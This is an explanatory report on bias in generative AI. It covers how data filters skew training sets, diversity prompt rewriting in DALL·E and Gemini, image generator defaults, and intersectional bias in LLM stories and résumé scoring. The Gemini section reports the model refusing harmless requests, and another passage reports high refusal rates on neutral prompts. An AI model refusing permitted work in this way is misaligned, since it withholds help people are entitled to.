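For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and combined them with narrower ones for graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI reports that this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no measurements. The card also describes the people DALL·E 3 generates by default as disproportionately white, female and young. OpenAI rewrote prompts to counter this tendency.

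That description and the Finnish comparison, in which DALL·E 3 drew hardly any women in gender-balanced occupations, can both be true, because a model can draw too many women overall and still draw too few at work. OpenAI's observation was based partly on early users' prompts, while the Finnish researchers asked specifically for workers.

### CLIP as a judge of quality

Safety filters target particular content, while quality filters are meant to select data that a model can learn from. For captioned images, the main problem is captions that don't describe the picture. Most captions in web datasets come from alt text, which describes an image on a web page for people who can't see it. Many sites leave it out, fill it with words like "blank", or write it to attract search engines.

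Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited the usual quality filter, which relies on CLIP. CLIP turns each image and its text into two lists of numbers and scores how closely the lists match. The developer keeps the pairs that score above a threshold. The researchers applied this filter to a 12.8-million-pair version of DataComp, a public benchmark whose largest collection holds 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. They kept the highest-scoring 30%, as DataComp's developers had done.

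To estimate pass rates by gender, they ran 100,000 of the images through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service, and used the roughly 11,000 that contained exactly one face. This group had 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more after. The researchers call this pattern exclusion amplification, in which groups already scarce in the collected data pass the filter less often and so become scarcer.

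The excess of men sounds more dramatic than the change in their share, so the table converts the results to shares. It also includes a second method, which uses CLIP to classify faces much as Bianchi and colleagues did, and English, which shifted far more.

| Share of the data | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Men among single faces (Rekognition) | 58.7% | 62.1% |
| Men among single faces (CLIP-based method) | 55.7% | 58.2% |
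| English among captions | 35.5% | about 57% |

English captions had a pass rate of 48%, which implies about 20% for all other languages combined. This gap is expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Western European languages, such as Spanish, Dutch and French, had the next highest pass rates. Languages that were rarer in the collected data tended to have lower pass rates.

Websites with non-Western country domains or hosted in non-Western countries also passed less often. News sites from the United States and Britain had much higher pass rates than those from elsewhere. In a repeat analysis limited to English captions, the gap between Western and non-Western sites shrank, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Language therefore explains only part of the regional gap.

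Whether men or women passed the filter more often depended on age. Among faces that Rekognition judged to be under 20, girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men. Above 20, men passed more often, and women in the older age groups had markedly lower pass rates than men of the same age. In both age ranges, the gender that passed more often was already the larger group before filtering. Comparing all men with all women would miss the higher exclusion rate among boys and young men.

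By contrast, captions containing "woman" or "women" had a pass rate of 61%, twice the average, partly because they are in English. But captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. The filter also changed which words appeared together. Captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also contained a word for women, while those with "technology" or "career" passed more often with a word for men. So a filter can strengthen a stereotype in the data even when it doesn't remove more of one group.

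One result contradicts exclusion amplification. When the researchers sorted faces by race, those labeled Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian. Faces labeled white made up about two thirds of the total but passed less often than those in two much smaller groups. White faces remained the majority after filtering, but by this measure the filter did not increase their share at the expense of Black faces.

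### What inferred demographics can show

All of these group labels are guesses, because nobody recorded the gender, age or race of the people in the pictures, and how someone identifies can't be determined automatically from a picture. On a small test set of people who had stated their race, the CLIP-based method was right 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for Latina women.

Labeling errors affect the measured share of each group more than the change in that share after filtering. Rekognition gives a face the same label before and after filtering, so a mistake affects both counts. It distorts the comparison mainly if mistakes are more common in the kinds of pictures that CLIP rejects. The race results are harder to interpret because CLIP both sorted the faces and did the filtering. They show how the filter treats faces that CLIP associates with a race, and people might classify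 those faces differently.

A difference in pass rates also doesn't prove that CLIP reacted to the person. Pictures from stock-photo agencies had the highest pass rate of any kind of site, 20 points above the next category. Agencies sell pictures through search, so they have reason to write accurate captions. If a group appears more often in stock photos, its pictures will pass more often even if CLIP ignores who is in them. That might explain the result for Black faces, but the audit did not test it. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to change the person in a picture while keeping the caption and source the same.

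Whatever the cause, a model trained on the result is trained on the same narrowed data, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better captions would help if the problem is how sites describe their pictures, but not if CLIP itself scores pictures of some people lower.

### Does the skew reach the trained model?

OpenAI's paired GLIDE models are direct evidence that a filter can change what an image generator produces. The clearest experiments on CLIP filtering involve models that recognize images rather than generate them. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on three datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each: English pairs selected by CLIP, pairs selected by a classifier the researchers trained themselves, and a random sample of English pairs.

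The model trained on CLIP's selection did best on standard tests, which consist mostly of Western images. But models trained on either filtered dataset did worse than the one trained on the random sample on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognizing household objects and landmarks from around the world. CLIP's bias toward English can't explain why its selection did worse on these tests, because the random sample was also in English. The researchers' own classifier had the same drawback, so the problem isn't specific to OpenAI's CLIP.

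Filtering by language alone has a similar but modest effect. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained on a billion English image-text pairs with one trained on a billion pairs from many languages. The English model recognized 46.1% of the objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, while the multilingual model recognized 48.3%. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the English model scored 0.6 percentage points higher.

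Translation can recover some of what an English-trained filter discards. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes translating the captions and then filtering the whole collection again with CLIP. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on data filtered using the original captions. Translating only the image-caption pairs that had already passed the filter did not give the same gain, which suggests that the first filtering had discarded useful images because of the language of their captions.

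These results show that the missing data affects what a model learns, but they don't show how much CLIP filtering changes generated pictures, because recognizing a Kenyan kitchen and drawing one are different tasks. Training without a quality filter did not eliminate gender bias in Wang and colleagues' models, which still matched a random picture to "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not help.

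### From blocklists to "educational" text

Hong and colleagues summarize three earlier audits that found the same problem in text filters. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist of mostly sexual words was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalized groups. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's quality filter favored text from wealthier, urban and larger schools. In AboutMe (2024), Lucy and colleagues ran a range of filters on website creators' descriptions of themselves and found that pass rates depended on the creator's topic and region.

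C4 exists with and without its blocklist, so researchers can measure what the list removes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They found 447,032 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The list removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

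But when speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the texts the classifier had flagged, they found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 37% is therefore a rough estimate of the blocklist's effect on everyday writing by Black Americans. Even without the blocklist, such documents made up only 0.11% of the dataset, so the choice of sources probably matters more than the filter.

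The blocklist also removed text that few people would want a model to imitate. The reviewers judged a larger share of the texts inappropriate or stereotyped in the version without the blocklist. Even in the version with it, they judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyped. These judgments are not very reliable, because the reviewers hardly agreed with one another on either question.

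Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text. These averages show the direction of each filter's bias, but not how much text it would remove.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared whose mentions seven filters remove. They searched English pages from Common Crawl for the names of people listed in the public database Wikidata, and recorded each person's gender and origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" refers to people from formerly colonized countries and to minorities such as African Americans.

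| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed women more often than men. The two quality filters removed men more often, and they changed the overall balance far more. Women accounted for about 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The word list reduced this by only 0.3 points, while the filter based on Reddit-linked pages raised it to 24.7%. That filter is similar to GPT-3's, which shows that a filter can favor text from wealthy areas without also favoring men.

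The word list's effect in practice would be larger than the table suggests, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4's developers discarded the whole page. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and it counts who appears in a text, not who wrote it.

Among the occupations of Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actor most often, although it was not one of the five most common in the data. This supports OpenAI's first explanation, that filters remove more material about women because more of the sexual material is about them. Removing pornography may well be right, but if it makes women appear less often in the data, the developer has to find more text about women elsewhere or accept the imbalance.

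Most recent datasets use a different kind of quality filter. Developers ask a large language model to rate sample pages for educational value, then train a small classifier to imitate its ratings, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. FineWeb-Edu, a leading example, selects educational pages from the web dataset FineWeb. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, the lowest share of any dataset they examined, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb.

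Some of this difference is expected in a collection of educational pages, but the filter also responds to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. On FineWeb-Edu's scale of 0 to 5, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of the pages crossed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting.

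The average score rose in all 26 subject areas, from science to literature. The large model that supplied the original ratings may have the same problem. On 100 pages where rewriting had raised the score most, students who followed the same instructions gave ratings 0.77 points lower than the model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not measure pass rates for groups of people, but the result implies that someone who explains a subject conversationally is less likely to pass than someone who presents the same facts like an encyclopedia. The rewriting may also have made pages clearer, in which case part of the higher score was deserved.

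### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web data carries serious risks. OpenAI warned that without its filter, DALL·E 2 could return violent or sexual images even for innocent prompts. In 2023, an investigation found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, one of LAION's largest datasets, and LAION withdrew the dataset as a result. LAION had already used automatic filters, so the finding is a reason not to rely on them alone.

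A quality filter can't replace a safety filter. Hong and colleagues found that about a quarter of the image-text pairs from websites categorized as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsafe passed the CLIP filter, not far below the average of 30%. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer who wants data that is both safe and high-quality therefore needs separate filters, each of which excludes different material.

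Quality filters do produce better models for the same amount of computing. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained on pages in many languages after only basic cleaning with models trained on the most educational 10% of pages. In the smallest models, selecting those pages raised the average test score from 38.5% to 41.4%. On a basic science test, the gain was 10 points.

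The models trained on the selected pages also scored 0.2 to 1 point higher than the others, depending on their size, on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages. The larger models used these pages only in the last part of training, so their scores had less opportunity to rise or fall. INCLUDE tests knowledge about a region, not how a model portrays the people there.

One reason for the good result may be that Sabolčec and colleagues selected the top 10% within each language instead of the top 10% overall, so no language could lose its share to English. CLIP filtering applies one threshold to everything, which raised English from 35.5% to about 57% of the captions in DataComp. The data used to train Sabolčec and colleagues' filter may matter too. A version trained only on English pages led to a score of 59.3% on a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.6% for a version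 trained on about a hundred languages. The scores for individual countries varied a lot, so this gap could be partly chance.

Separate thresholds work for languages because software can usually identify the language of a page. They are harder to apply to groups such as older women or gay people, because the developer would first have to label everyone in the data, which leads to errors and privacy problems. OpenAI's reweighting avoids explicit labels, but the developer must keep the unfiltered data for comparison and check that the weights work for the groups in question.

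Outsiders can seldom tell which of these steps a developer has taken. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that newer ones tend to give less detail about filtering. In its report on Gemma, for instance, Google says only that it used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. Outsiders can't calculate a pass rate without the rules or the original data.

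## Prompts rewritten for diversity: DALL·E and Gemini

Correcting a model's training data means retraining the model, which is slow and expensive. Changing the prompt is much cheaper. In many products, the company's software can add words to a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. If a user types "a photo of a firefighter", the generator might receive "a photo of a firefighter, woman".

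This works because when a prompt doesn't specify what a person looks like, the model fills in the details, so repeated requests for a firefighter show its default. Suppose a model shows women in 5% of its firefighter pictures, but draws whichever gender the prompt names. If the software adds "man" or "woman" at random to every prompt, the share of women rises to 50%. If it adds them to only half of the prompts, the share is 27.5%. The added words don't change the model, so without them the share returns to 5%.

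### OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2

In July 2022, OpenAI announced such a change for DALL·E 2, in addition to its earlier correction for the safety filter. The new change applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

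OpenAI didn't give the percentages behind that figure. If it is a ratio of two percentages, users can have reported seeing people of diverse backgrounds at most about 8% of the time before the change, since a twelvefold rise from 8.3% reaches 100%. A rise from 1% to 12% would also fit. Whether users notice people of diverse backgrounds is also a much weaker test than whether the images match the world's population.

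OpenAI didn't say how the technique worked, but users found a clue by entering the prompt "person holding a sign that says", which stops where the sign's text should begin. In September 2022, The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reported that some of the resulting signs contained words for a race or gender. This would be expected if the software had added such words to the end of the prompt. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of problems with AI, summarizes a similar report that DALL·E 2 seemed to be covertly adding "black" and "female". These examples are good evidence that OpenAI added words, but they don't show how often.

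Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher, told The Daily Beast that the fix was a "band-aid" because the bias was still in the model, but she preferred it to getting only images of white men.

### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

OpenAI disclosed more about DALL·E 3. In ChatGPT, a language model expands a short request into a detailed one, and OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions so that it would describe people more diversely. The system card lists side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Traits could also spread from one person to another. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

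OpenAI scored several versions on how well they produced the behavior it wanted. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the adjusted ones 64.0. Having a second model revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the adjusted instructions alone because the extra step would have made the product slower and more complex.

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, examined the rewritten prompts. The rewritten prompt for "a group of rich people" began "A diverse group of", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some diversity. The rewritten prompt for "rich people" didn't mention diversity, and the images generally showed little. They also requested "a successful person" 20 times. None of the rewritten prompts specified ethnicity, gender or age, and every image showed someone who looked like a young white man.

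Adding a word like "diverse" to a prompt can help when the picture shows a group, because one picture can include several kinds of people. A picture of one person can't show that variety, so the software has to specify different traits each time a user makes the request.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google launched a feature for generating images of people in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. The incident later came up in the debate over US rules on ideological bias in AI.

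In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the prompt describes. Raghavan said the model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. He didn't say whether the tuning affected the model, the prompts or both, so Google's account doesn't confirm that hidden rewriting was the cause.

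Whatever the method, a rule designed for generic prompts fails on specific ones if it only checks whether the user named a race. Neither "a soldier" nor "a German soldier in 1943" names one, so the rule adds variety to both, even though the place and date in the second prompt make most of that variety implausible. A better rule would check whether the prompt implies a race, which requires knowledge of history. Meta had the same problem as Google. Baum and Villasenor mention that its image generator drew racially diverse Founding Fathers of the United States.

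Language models have much of this knowledge. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025), four of them rewrote prompts, including five taken from the viral posts about Gemini. They mostly handled the historical prompts correctly, although Mistral's rewrites specified women in three of four pictures of a king of England, and ChatGPT's specified a female pope. They did worse on long, detailed prompts written by experienced users, in one case omitting the gun from a request for a soldier with a gun.

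Image generators may also still be too cautious. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) tested several generators with prompts that described a scene without specifying a trait such as race or religion. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The prompts were built from recorded stereotypes, so everyday requests probably fail less often.

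### What current generators draw

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral prompts, generating 400 images per prompt with each model. Of the 3,200 images, software classified 96.4% as showing a white person. Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, while GPT drew men 70.6% of the time. The share of men also depended on the wording, especially for GPT:

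| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The audit classified faces with DeepFace, which in other tests often labeled women as men. GPT's true share of men may therefore be lower than reported, but this error can't explain Gemini's large majority of women. The racial result is less certain for Gemini. The audit also measured skin color, and for the prompt "a person", over 70% of Gemini's images fell in the third of six skin types or darker, where the first is the palest. Warm lighting and makeup can darken measured skin, but DeepFace may also have labeled some people white when a human viewer would not. About 90% of GPT's images were in the two palest types, which fits the racial labels better.

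Balestrio suggests that Gemini's preference for women may overcorrect for an earlier male bias. The audit couldn't test this without access to the steps between prompt and picture.

Later models still have strong defaults. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 with prompts based on software engineering lectures. Two people labeled each of the 500 images, which avoids the problems with DeepFace. By the paper's counts, GPT Image 2 drew a man in 93% of its pictures of one person, while 52% of the people in its group pictures were men. Compared with US bachelor's students in computer science, about 74% of whom are men, the model overrepresented men in pictures of one person and underrepresented them in groups.

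The researchers conclude that both models draw groups with varied skin tones. Their detailed counts support this for GPT Image 2 (91% in mixed groups) but not for Imagen 4 (44%). These counts seem to be of people rather than pictures. Imagen 4 also drew few women even in groups (about 20%), and the gender of another 16% was unclear.

Midjourney, another commercial generator, drew a man in 73.9% of 134 images for prompts about 67 occupations, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work. Each prompt produced only one image, so the figures show the overall tendency but not how Midjourney tends to depict any particular job.

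Hidden instructions can also add skew. Some newer generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, and the developer gives that model standing instructions, called a system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, decoded the language model's internal representation of neutral prompts into text and often found gendered words. Removing the system prompt made these words much less common. The people described in the decoded text matched those in the pictures only 64% of the time, so the system prompt can't account for all the skew.

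Park and colleagues then had the language model write a new system prompt for each request. This method, FairPro, keeps any trait the user specified and varies only the others. A request for "a female data engineer" still produces women, but their age and ethnicity can differ. FairPro made the people in the pictures more varied, and the pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before.

### When the user asks for diversity

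Users can also write diversity instructions themselves. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts that asked for diversity, using five models and five occupations. The table shows some of the contrasting results.

| Model and occupation | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity prompt | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
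|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 70% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 90% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

FLUX's images of software engineers became more diverse, but its images of nurses barely changed. Grok-2's images went from showing no women to showing only women, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's images replaced white nurses with an equally uniform set of Black nurses. Each figure comes from at most ten images, so differences of 20 or 30 points could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain complete reversals.

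The reversals make sense if the generator produces each picture separately. Nine previous pictures of women don't affect the tenth, so if the generator treats "diverse" as a request for a woman, it draws a woman every time. Balance requires someone or something to plan the whole set. In Peinl's tests, the language models could write four prompts at once, and for doctors they usually specified two men and two women. Fair Diffusion, described earlier, balances the set by choosing the gender at random for each image.

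Even well-planned prompts work only if the generator follows them. Dai and colleagues tested this with Qwen-Image, an open model from China, in scenes where it tended to draw a stereotype. Where all three pictures from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, the model drew the stereotype 97% of the time when asked for it. When asked for the opposite, it drew the opposite 54% of the time and the stereotype 31% of the time. If software requested each half the time, about 64% of the pictures would show the stereotype and 27% the opposite. These scenes were chosen for their strong defaults, so the imbalance would be smaller for most prompts.

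Naming a group also doesn't guarantee that the model depicts it as favorably as others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) specified race, gender and job in prompts to 27 generators, then scored the faces with three programs that estimate attractiveness. White faces scored higher than Black ones on average. The programs may themselves favor white faces, so the study also used them to score photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap was 0.61 standard deviations in the generated images and 0.23 in the photographs. The programs agree only moderately with human raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, adding "Black" to a prompt can correct the number of Black people in the pictures without making the model depict them as favorably as white people.

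### What should the pictures match?

OpenAI's stated aim in 2022 was to match the world's population. The best argument for matching a population is accuracy. Peinl points out that under 3% of professional firefighters in Germany are women, so pictures showing equal numbers of men and women would misrepresent the job. Equal numbers can also be unflattering to women, as they would greatly exaggerate women's share of convicted criminals. But it is hard to decide which population to match. Pictures of firefighters made for a German user could match Germany or the world, and for many narrower subjects nobody has the statistics. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL·E 3's defaults might not match the population of any particular culture.

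An equal split requires no statistics, and it lets members of every group see themselves in roles where they are rare. When people told Fiesler that AI should reflect reality, she asked, "what's wrong with reflecting a better world than what we have?" But the target depends on how the developer divides people. White people would appear in a third of the pictures with three racial categories, and in a seventh with seven. Some equal splits also seem arbitrary. When Peinl had ChatGPT rewrite "a happy couple", it made half of the couples same-sex.

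Matching the people in an image to its time and place would have prevented Gemini's historical errors. Baum and Villasenor argue that realistic street scenes in present-day Reykjavik and Tokyo should also show different mixes of people. But models learn facts and stereotypes from the same data. They associate "Viking" with white people and "CEO" with men, and software that reduces bias has to distinguish the fact from the stereotype. In Dai and colleagues' tests, methods for reducing stereotypes improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the relevant stereotype, but by at most 2.9 when the software had to find it in a database.

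Asking the user helps because only the user knows what the picture is for. Peinl suggests settings for personal preferences, or defaults based on the user's country. But a question before every picture would be annoying, and people who ignore the settings still need a default. Someone who wants a single picture for a slide may never notice that the model has a default.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different prompts. A generator can respect any trait the user specifies and follow the context when a place or date makes the answer clear. The dispute is mainly about open, present-day prompts like "a CEO", where accuracy and wider representation require different pictures. Any default for these prompts favors one goal over the other, so it helps if users can read and change the rewritten prompt. Users of DALL·E 2 had to infer the rewriting from words that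 appeared on signs in its images, but DALL·E 3 made its rewriting visible.

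## Stories and résumés: race, gender and age in combination

Most of the image audits above compared men with women, or white people with Black people, one trait at a time. Such comparisons can miss intersectional bias, which is bias against a combination of traits that doesn't show when each trait is examined alone. Suppose a model scores equally good résumés out of 100 and gives these averages:

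| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Black | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Both races | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Black men and white women score 10 points below Black women and white men, but an auditor who compares scores only by race or only by gender finds no gap.

When groups are combined, opposite gaps within them can nearly cancel out. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, with names, work histories and skills assigned at random. Overall, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, but Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points above white women. Even these small differences matter near a cutoff. If employers hired everyone who scored 80 or more, Black men's chance of being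 hired would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher. The CLIP filter described earlier showed a similar reversal, excluding boys more often than girls but older women more often than older men.

### Stories that leave identity open

Many studies of bias in text name a group in the prompt, for example by asking a model to complete a sentence about a Black woman's job. This tests what the model associates with that group, but people who ask for a story often don't specify anyone's race. For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues therefore used prompts that didn't specify race, gender or sexual orientation. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

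They wrote 50 scenarios about school, work and relationships, each in two versions. One was neutral, such as a story about an American student who excels in science. The other added a power relation, such as an American star student who mentors a struggling one. Each model generated 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts.

The researchers inferred the characters' gender from pronouns, titles and words like "mother". They inferred race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records, which list the names and self-reported race of 27 million people. About 72% of people named Maria are Hispanic, so each Maria in a story counted as 0.72 of a Hispanic character. For Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander names, which the voter records don't separate, they used names from Wikipedia.

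White characters made up 71% to 84% of characters in the neutral stories, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the US population. Adding a power relation brought in more minority characters, but mostly in the weaker role. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories of all five models.

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
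|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

The models wrote 75,000 school stories of each kind. In those with a power relation, Maria was the struggling student in about 18% and the star in about 0.5%. Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception that comes only from PaLM 2.

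The last column shows Shieh and colleagues' subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the dominant ones. A value above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. In school stories, the median across the five models was 0.45 for Asian women and 7.7 for Asian men. In work stories, it was 3.75 for Asian women, while Asian men showed no clear difference. A single figure for women, or for Asian characters, would hide these reversals.

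The paper's abstract gives much larger ratios, in the hundreds and thousands. The highest, about 1,309, is for Hispanic male students in Claude 2.0's stories. To calculate it, the researchers counted only names whose probability of indicating the group met a threshold, repeated this for every threshold from 1% to 100%, and took the median ratio. Few characters with distinctively Hispanic names were star students, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero and gives a huge result. Juan's ratio of 184, for example, is based on 12 star students, and 12 more would halve it. The direction of the bias is well supported, but Maria's 18% and 0.5% give a better idea of what a reader would notice.

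The way names are counted can reverse the result. Asian women were more often star students when the researchers counted all names, but when they counted only distinctively Asian names, the ratio for Asian women in ChatGPT 4's school stories was 173 in the opposite direction. This is probably because counting all names treats a small fraction of every Sarah as Asian, so the first result partly reflects how the models use common names. Names also reveal little about some groups. Hardly any name in the stories had even a 10% probability of belonging to a Native American, so the researchers can't tell from the name whether a character called James is Native American.

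In the paper's sample prompts, the word "American" always describes the dominant character, who also comes first. The weaker character is often a foreigner, such as Ahmed from Cairo or a Maria from Mexico who struggles in Spanish class. The models may have produced foreigners as a contrast to "American" rather than because the role called for someone likely to fail. A prompt in which the American needs help could separate these explanations.

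### Older men and younger women

Age stereotypes are easier to check than most others, because a person's true age is often on record. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) traced one combination of age and gender from web content to ChatGPT's output.

The researchers began with about 657,000 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbor". People who labeled the faces judged the women to be younger than the men on average. Because the labelers' own stereotypes might have influenced these judgments, the researchers also examined photographs of celebrities whose ages were known. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger on Google and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps may reflect whom the entertainment industry hires and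 promotes, rather than distortion by the websites.

US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's images showed men as older. The census figures that include both age and gender cover whole industries rather than single occupations, so this comparison can't show whether women in a particular job, such as surgeon, are younger than men.

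GPT-2, a 2019 language model, showed a related skew in text. It associated roles like "chairman of the board" with men and older people, and roles like "secretary" with women and younger people. Across all the categories, the correlation between the gender and age associations was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But in the census, an occupation's median age has no correlation with the share of its workers who are women. The GPT-2 result is about associations with roles, so it doesn't show that the model associates a female chair with a younger age than a male one.

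Next, the researchers tested whether images affect people's beliefs. Some of the 459 participants used Google to find and upload a picture of someone in each of 22 occupations, then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before making its estimates. Compared with the control group's estimates, those of participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman were 1.75 years lower, and those of participants who had uploaded a picture of a man were 0.64 years higher.

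But participants chose their own pictures, so these differences partly reflect what they already believed. Even in the control group, people gave age estimates 2.15 years lower for occupations they considered mostly female. Among those who had searched for pictures, the gap was 0.84 years wider. That 0.84-year difference is a better estimate of the pictures' effect, and is much smaller than the 5.5-year gap the paper reports between people who uploaded pictures of women and people who uploaded pictures of men.

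Finally, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They supplied men's and women's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT chose the names itself, the women were 1.3 years younger than the men.

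ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. Because ChatGPT had given the men more experience, the scores don't show how it would judge a man and a woman with the same résumé.

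### The same résumé under different names

Researchers answer that question with experiments that change only the name. The results also matter for allocative harm, since employers already use software to screen applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) mentions a June 2026 ruling that Workday, which makes such software, must face claims that its tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The experiments below test general-purpose models, not Workday's product.

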